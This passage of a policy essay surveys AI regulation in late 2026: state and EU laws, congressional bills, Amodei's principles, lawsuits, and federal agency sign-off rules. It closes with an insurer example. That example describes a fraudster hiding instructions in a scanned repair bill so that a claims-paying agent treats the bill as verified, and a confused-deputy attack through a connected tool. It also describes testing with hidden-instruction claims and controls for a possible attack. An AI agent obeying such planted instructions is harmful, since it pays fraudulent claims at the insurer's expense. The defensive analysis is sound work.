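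A power to stop can make deployment depend on safeguards, though only once an official learns of a problem and acts. The US government has shown that it can do this at short notice. It relied on export controls when it halted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

A licensing requirement puts the burden on the developer, who cannot release a model until the government approves it. The White House considered such a requirement in May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that certain frontier models would have needed government clearance before release, and that the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the idea to the review of new drugs. The order President Trump signed in June instead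 created a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. China's rules are closer to a licence. Since 2023, many public chatbots there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, although the assessment mostly covers political and other forbidden content.

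| Tool | Example | If the safeguards are inadequate | What deployment depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a safety policy | California's SB 53 | The developer may release the model if it follows its own policy | Paperwork, and whatever the developer chose to promise |
| Duty to be audited | New York City's rule on hiring tools | The auditor reports the problem, and use may continue | Paperwork, unless the law adds a consequence |
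| Power to stop or withdraw | US export controls; the European Commission's powers over AI models | The system runs until an official acts | Safeguards, if officials find the fault in time |
| Licence in advance | China's registration of public chatbots | The system stays off the market | Safeguards, if the licence covers the relevant danger |

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

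The duty to comply gives a voluntary promise some legal force. If a company's framework commits it to halt at some threshold and it carries on, it may be breaking the law. But the company sets the threshold and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Since the company chooses which promises take on legal force, a cautious legal department has a reason to promise little. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

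The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, which passed in early 2026, as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. By his account, none of the three forbids releasing a system that poses an unreasonable risk. He had preferred transparency because nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 what form the risks would take, and early rules might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, modelled on those for aviation,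 that would let the government block or reverse a release.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Certification would be optional, so a developer could release an uncertified model and accept the greater legal exposure. The threat of damages would take the place of a legal condition on release, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

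### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider does not need the European Commission's approval before release, and the act sets no level of risk at which the provider must withhold the model.

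The code of practice that accompanies the act fills part of that gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, so the condition covers training as well as release. Signatories must set out their criteria in advance, leave a safety margin and report their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. But each company writes and applies its own criteria. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, though companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they meet the act's requirements.

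Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and call on a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials can therefore act when they think a company accepts too much risk, but usually only after the model is in use. Withdrawal from the market also does not affect a model that its developer keeps for internal research in California.

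### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Amodei regards the accord as support for steps like his own embedded evaluators. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it places no legal duty on the companies to be audited.

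Congress had no frontier safety law to replace it. The most developed attempt began with a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety plans and, every six months, hire licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per day.

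The effect of that penalty depends on the size of the company. One violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, which is 73% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million and 0.7% for one that brings in $50 billion. A large company will file its reports to avoid a fine of that size, but the fine alone won't lead it to withdraw a profitable model.

The draft's sponsors split it into 11 bills and put the safety rules into a separate one, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It adds incident reports and reviews by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The News International reports that it would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined vote in December. But on 1 December Trahan was still rewriting the bill and might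 proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

In the Senate, negotiators discussed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking them (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Of the ideas before Congress, the proposal came closest to the ban that New York dropped, because the only reasonable step with some models may be not to release them.

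In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen asked for firmer terms. It wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, and it wanted mandatory independent audits for models used internally as well as those on sale.

### Amodei's five principles

At the end of November Amodei proposed that a law for developers at or near the frontier should contain at least five things. Mynavi News sets them out:

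- **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally and when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or a third party that it approves, tests the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, officials can block its release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
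- **Embedded evaluators.** Every company has to host them, as Anthropic has volunteered to do.
- **A waiting period.** A developer waits about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
- **Standards tied to capability.** Officials can block the training or deployment of a model that has reached a given level of ability without meeting the matching safety and security standards.

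The second and fifth principles would turn an if-then commitment into law and give someone other than the developer authority to enforce it. They also cover training and internal use, while Amodei's June proposal dealt mainly with release.

In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod" for the loop in which AI builds better AI. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 270 days and slow progress by a third. If automation later cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would stretch the cycle to 100 days and slow progress by nine-tenths. However fast the loop became, the developer could complete only about four cycles a year.

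In the same illustration, the developer starts with two cycles a year, so the rule would still let the pace double. It also doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI made a similar objection, saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams. The agency's power to extend the wait therefore matters more than the wait's starting length.

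Anthropic had lobbied for much less. In October the company circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to block a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

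The word "imminent" excludes many serious risks. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people, it would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, 20 times the number in the draft. A judge could still find that no such attack was imminent.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was harsher after Amodei's essay, observing that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it included none of what the essay recommends. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws, and said a fair test would be to write the bill Amodei describes and see whether the company backs it.

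### OpenAI, Sanders and the courts

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, responding to a court filing by Florida, also said the company would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". Rules for the whole industry would address the complaint that a careful developer loses ground to its rivals, but the offer doesn't specify what those rules should forbid.

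Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and halt the development of other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". As with the pause on gain-of-function research, the government can meet the condition for ending this pause by itself. A president who disliked AI could also prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving the department unstaffed.

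The scope of the ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some current models already qualify. The press release from the day of introduction, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a narrower test, requiring that the system exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity.

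On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to immediately bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair competition, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and flouting the state's policy on safe AI development. The complaint also cites a state law that prevents a developer from escaping blame by saying that its AI acted autonomously.

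The case relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote executives on the chance of disaster, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports, and cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If such warnings help plaintiffs win, companies will have a reason to say less about risk when regulators and evaluators need more information.

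Two other requests to courts are closer to conditional permission. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was pending in mid-November. Eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values. The second condition may be impossible to meet with present methods, in which case the order would work as a pause.

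| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would decide | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Training, use or release of models that fail the standards; early use of a new model to improve its successor | A government agency, with approved testers | Essay, 30 November |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use that poses an imminent, very large risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Circulating in October |
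| OpenAI's call for national rules | Not specified in detail | The federal government | Company position |
| FRONTIER Act | Deployment of dangerous models | The federal government | Under revision on 1 December |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, permanently; other advanced development until rules exist | A new federal department | Introduced on 23 September |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Any model more capable than a defendant's best current one | A California court | Filed on 12 November |

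### Regulators, incumbents and borders

Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor officials can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, and that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

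Regulators who lack expertise could set the standards and have approved private evaluators do the testing. Developers might then choose the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic's June framework proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes. This helps if somebody knows how to run the right tests. If nobody does, the outcome depends on whether models may run by default. A regulator with a power to stop models will leave a dangerous one running, while a licensing office will hold back a safe one. Westover and Sheffield's point is therefore a strong objection to a power to stop, and to licences that officials grant too readily. It is a weak argument for having no rules, since developers don't know how to run the right tests either.

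Officials can also abuse such a power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the people who would hold the "kill switch", according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei did ask for protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions in his June essay, and wanted to limit the power to four kinds of risk. Published criteria and a right of appeal would have improved the government's handling of Fable 5.

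Le Pogam also complains that only rich companies can afford the lawyers, so the incumbents would write the rules and shut out everyone else. Most of the American proposals exempt small developers. The June House draft, for instance, applied its strictest duties only above $500 million in revenue. But an exemption based on revenue could also let a small company release a dangerous model unexamined. The more serious worry is about who drafts the law, since Anthropic's October bill would have made it hard for any official to stop Anthropic.

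National rules also apply only within a country's borders. The EU can withdraw a model from its market, but American developers train elsewhere. American law would cover most of the leading companies, so the main gap would be China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every new American model had to wait 90 days and Chinese developers faced no delay, the lead would last for two to four generations of models. In practice it should last longer, because Chinese developers depend partly on American releases.

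In reply, Amodei proposes slowing China by other means. He supports three bills that would track advanced chips sold abroad, tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Business Times reports that OpenAI also backs the bills, and that lawmakers were trying to fit them into a defence bill due before the end of the year. Sanders and Casar would make international agreements official American policy, which would be a first step towards something like MIRI's draft treaty.

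### Federal law and stricter states

A federal law could also weaken the country's AI rules by overriding state laws. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order, without waiting for a new law, that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding funds from states that had them. He argued that a single national framework would help the country keep pace with China. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, responded that "an executive order can't block states", according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

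The June House draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, while letting them regulate its use. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. Companies would follow one set of rules instead of several, and people in the other 47 states would gain some protection. But states could not have gone beyond transparency and restored New York's original ban on unreasonable risk.

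Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Amodei now wants the same rule in most areas, although Anthropic's October draft would have overridden certain state laws. He adds that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits when it has failed to take reasonable care. thezvi agrees on both points, but would let federal law override state laws on mundane subjects such as labels on AI-generated content.

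Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses with the old Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. They will be short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto from a president who has resisted broad federal oversight. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

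## Conditions set by organisations that use AI

A hospital can set conditions on an AI tool it buys without waiting for Congress, because it controls its own records, network and staff accounts. It can refuse to connect the tool until the vendor meets those conditions. Companies and government agencies can do the same, and security staff already have a procedure for it that is much older than the dispute about frontier AI.

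### Authorisation to operate

An American federal agency may not run a computer system until a senior official has signed an authorisation to operate. Staff first define what belongs to the system and how much harm a failure could do. They then choose security controls suited to that level of harm from a catalogue kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An assessor tests the controls and lists the weaknesses that remain, and staff write a dated plan for fixing them. The official reads all of this and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

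The authorisation covers a stated system and use. It usually expires on a set date unless the agency monitors the system continuously. The official can withdraw it earlier if the risk grows. The system therefore stays off by default and may go offline again if a safeguard later fails. Because a named person accepted the risk, the agency can't blame the vendor for the decision to use the system.

The procedure is harder to apply to AI because the buyer usually can't inspect the model's weights or training data and has to test the tool from outside. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that buyers struggled with early testing and continuous evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Government guidance tells agencies to test a product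 before they sign the contract and, in independent evaluations, to use data the vendor cannot see, since the vendor could otherwise tune its product to the test.

### The rules for American agencies

In 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It mainly urges federal agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also requires them to follow seven minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that diagnosing patients and deciding who gets benefits are high-impact. Having a person check the output does not by itself exempt a use.

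Before deployment, the agency must test the tool and complete an impact assessment, which covers the tool's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk signs it. Once the tool is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer human review and an appeal to people harmed by the decisions, and take feedback from users and the public, but OMB requires these last two steps only where appropriate.

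This signature doesn't replace the authorisation to operate. For a tool that reads breast scans, the authorisation covers questions such as whether an intruder could alter the images. The impact assessment covers whether the tool misses tumours, since even a very secure tool can miss many.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. OMB allows two exceptions. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it.

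The weakest point is the choice of who signs off. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the results the tool is meant to deliver. That official understands the work but also has the most to lose by refusing. The independent reviewer can only comment, whereas OpenAI's September guidelines give every senior reviewer a veto over a training run. OMB's memorandum does not cover national security systems. The Department of Defense reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommended in October that the department define roles and responsibilities in the forum meant to resolve problems with responsible AI.

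### What agencies did at the deadline

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some had complied, others had reclassified their uses of AI, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, listed 90 high-impact uses in operation, including help with reviewing colonoscopies and breast exams, and filled in the compliance details for all of them. It had retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the monitoring rules were unfinished and that nobody had completed the independent review. If the inventory was right, NASA should have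 stopped using the tool.

The deadline led agencies to stop some uses, so the rule has some effect. But the agencies reported this evidence themselves, and a completed form does not show that a tool works well.

An agency can also avoid the conditions by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Agencies other than the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, and the number each called high-impact varied widely, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial tally of the same data, counts 445 high-impact uses and another 110 that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but agencies declared were not. Agencies therefore overrode the presumption for about one in five of these 555 uses. Most of the 3,600 uses were still pilots or at an earlier stage,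 so many of the conditions did not yet apply to them.

Some of those declarations are surely right, because a tool can work in a sensitive area without deciding anything important. But the line is hard to draw, as hiring shows. OMB presumes that screening job applicants is high-impact, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that tools that help evaluate applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If software scores 500 applications and a manager reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 480, even though the manager chooses whom to hire.

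### Guidance on AI agents

NIST is adapting its catalogue of controls to AI through overlays. An overlay starts from a standard set of controls and adds, removes or adjusts some of them for a particular technology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes five, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. As of 20 October 2026 the project listed only a concept paper and a discussion draft on predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released for comment in January. Organisations that want to use agents therefore have no finished overlay to follow, though the catalogue already has controls for limiting access, keeping logs and managing changes to software.

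The project's new name is misleading, because the overlays have no particular connection to the superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban. In September President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and for now both terms cover the same systems, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

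The most detailed official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand wrote together. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a simpler tool could do the job, or whether the job needs doing at all.

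In one of their scenarios, an agent approves purchases. To save trouble, its owner gives it wide access to finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little access gets a system with more access to act for them.

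To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving an agent only the access that each task needs, and increasing its independence in stages. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a human must approve an action. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations should be able to interrupt or halt their agents, but none of this advice is binding.

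### An insurer's claims agent

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to read claims and issue payments. Anyone can file a claim, so anyone can write text that the agent will read. A dishonest customer could hide an instruction in a scanned repair bill, telling the agent to treat the bill as already verified.

Read literally, the six agencies' advice rules out many versions of this plan. Injury claims contain medical records, and a wrong decision about treatment may do harm that no later payment can undo, so the insurer should refuse to use the agent for those claims. It should also refuse any product whose vendor won't disclose changes to the model, because it could not know whether its own tests still applied. For lost luggage worth less than $100, ordinary software that checks a receipt against a policy may be enough.

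That leaves claims for damaged phones and luggage, where losses are small and the insurer can correct most mistakes. Even these claims contain personal data, so a cautious insurer might at first let the agent recommend payments but not make them. Suppose the agent has done this for six months with good results, and the head of claims is now asked to let it make payments for the next three months. The conditions and figures below are illustrative.

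| Gate | Condition | How the insurer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Data the agent may read | The claim, the policy and the repair bill, but no medical records or other customers' files | Testers try to make the agent open forbidden files |
| Actions it may take | Paying the account already on file or passing the claim to a person; it may not refuse a claim | The payment system rejects any other instruction |
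| Approval above a set sum | A person approves every payment over $500, and the agent's own payments stop at $50,000 a day | Managers plant false claims among those awaiting approval |
| Logging | A log that the agent cannot alter records each document, payment and model version | An auditor reconstructs 50 payments a month |
| Switching off | The manager on call can cancel the agent's access to payments within five minutes | Unannounced drills, including at night |
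| Change of model | The authorisation ends when the vendor changes the model | Software compares the current version with the approved one every morning |

If the agent can make four payments a minute, an attacker who controls it could take $2,000 a minute without exceeding the $500 limit. Without a daily limit, the loss over a ten-hour night would be $1.2 million. The daily limit stops it at $50,000.

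Now suppose the vendor replaces the model one evening without notice. The insurer's software detects the new version at eight the next morning, after the agent has made 90 payments overnight. The authorisation no longer applies, so the manager on call cancels the agent's access. Staff review the 90 payments and take over the day's claims. At 10 minutes each, the 300 daily claims take 50 hours, a full day's work for about seven people. If the insurer has already dismissed those people, the head of claims will be under great pressure to switch the agent back on before anyone has tested the new version.

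The insurer keeps 300 test claims that contain hidden instructions and that the vendor has never seen. The old model followed none of the instructions, which put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 1%. The new model follows six, or 2%. A fraudster can try repeatedly, and at that rate the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts works is about 64%.

The head of claims refuses to renew the authorisation. The insurer could ask the vendor to restore the old model, but the same problem might return with the next update. A better fix is to have separate software confirm each bill with the repair shop before allowing payment. A hidden instruction may still mislead the agent, but the agent can no longer pay an unconfirmed bill. The insurer also starts checking the model version before every payment instead of once a day. After new tests, the head of claims can sign a new authorisation.

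### Bans and unapproved tools

An organisation could avoid the work of setting conditions by banning AI. The main objection is that some staff will use it anyway, on personal phones and accounts that the employer can't monitor. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, the use of tools to get around the block rose significantly, and a company's ban is usually easier to evade than a country's. Employees who evade a ban have a reason not to admit it, so it is hard to measure how often this happens.

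Whether banning chatbots or providing an approved one is safer depends on how much riskier the unapproved tools are. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers. Under a ban, 200 of them secretly paste claims into public chatbots. If the insurer provides an approved chatbot, 900 use it and only 20 still use outside ones. The ban therefore leads to 900 fewer people using the approved tool and 180 more using unapproved ones. It makes data leaks more likely overall if an unapproved user is more than five times as risky as an approved one, since 900 ÷ 180 = 5. That seems plausible if the approved tool keeps logs and is covered by a contract protecting customers' data. If the vendor of the approved tool is careless with data, the ban may be safer.

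The insurer can enforce a ban much more easily against an agent that issues payments than against a chatbot. The agent needs access to the payment system, which the insurer controls, while a chatbot needs only a phone and some copied text. The insurer still has to watch for employees who let an agent operate their computer under their own login. But the more power a tool needs inside the organisation, the more realistic it is to refuse it outright.

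Pausing every use of AI doesn't by itself produce better rules. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that backs loans, told GAO that all 21 AI uses on its 2024 list had been "either decommissioned, never deployed, or paused as of March 2025" so that it could check them against new presidential orders. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency had begun a new round of pilots by June. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general said it still needed an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and better labelling of high-impact uses. The agency had time to do some of this work during the pause, but nobody had made it a condition for restarting.

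Gates can also be in place without providing a real check. Dudley (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that cloud companies pay the "independent" assessors who check the security of their services for the government. An assessor known for failing products may lose customers. A gate inside an insurer can also fail if a clerk has to approve hundreds of payments a day and nearly all of them are fine, because after a few weeks the clerk may approve them without reading them.

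An approval process that has never refused a tool may still be sound, because teams that know the standard may submit only tools that meet it. Planting false cases is a better test. If managers add 20 false claims a month to an insurer's approval queue and the clerks approve 15, their review hardly works as a safeguard. The insurer should then give each clerk fewer claims to review or withdraw its AI agent's access, since it authorised the agent on the assumption that the clerks would catch most false claims.

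### Risks an adopter can't control

The insurer's conditions, however strict, apply only to how its own staff and systems use a model. By the time it sees a product, the developer has finished training the model and has probably used it internally for months. The insurer can't find out whether somebody stole the weights. If it refuses to buy, other customers can still use the same model to attack computer systems or get help with a weapon.

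Hugging Face could have reduced the damage from the July attack with better security, but no condition on its own use of AI would have stopped agents that were running in OpenAI's test.

Large buyers have some influence over developers. A government or a group of insurers could refuse to buy from any company that doesn't admit outside evaluators or report incidents, and a developer that wanted the contracts would have reason to agree. This pressure works best on products that developers want to sell to those buyers, and much less well on research models that developers keep in-house.

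Organisations that use AI would still need to set their own conditions if training were halted. Under most proposals for a pause, companies could keep using the models they already have, and an AI agent that processes insurance claims with one of those models could still obey an instruction hidden in a repair bill.
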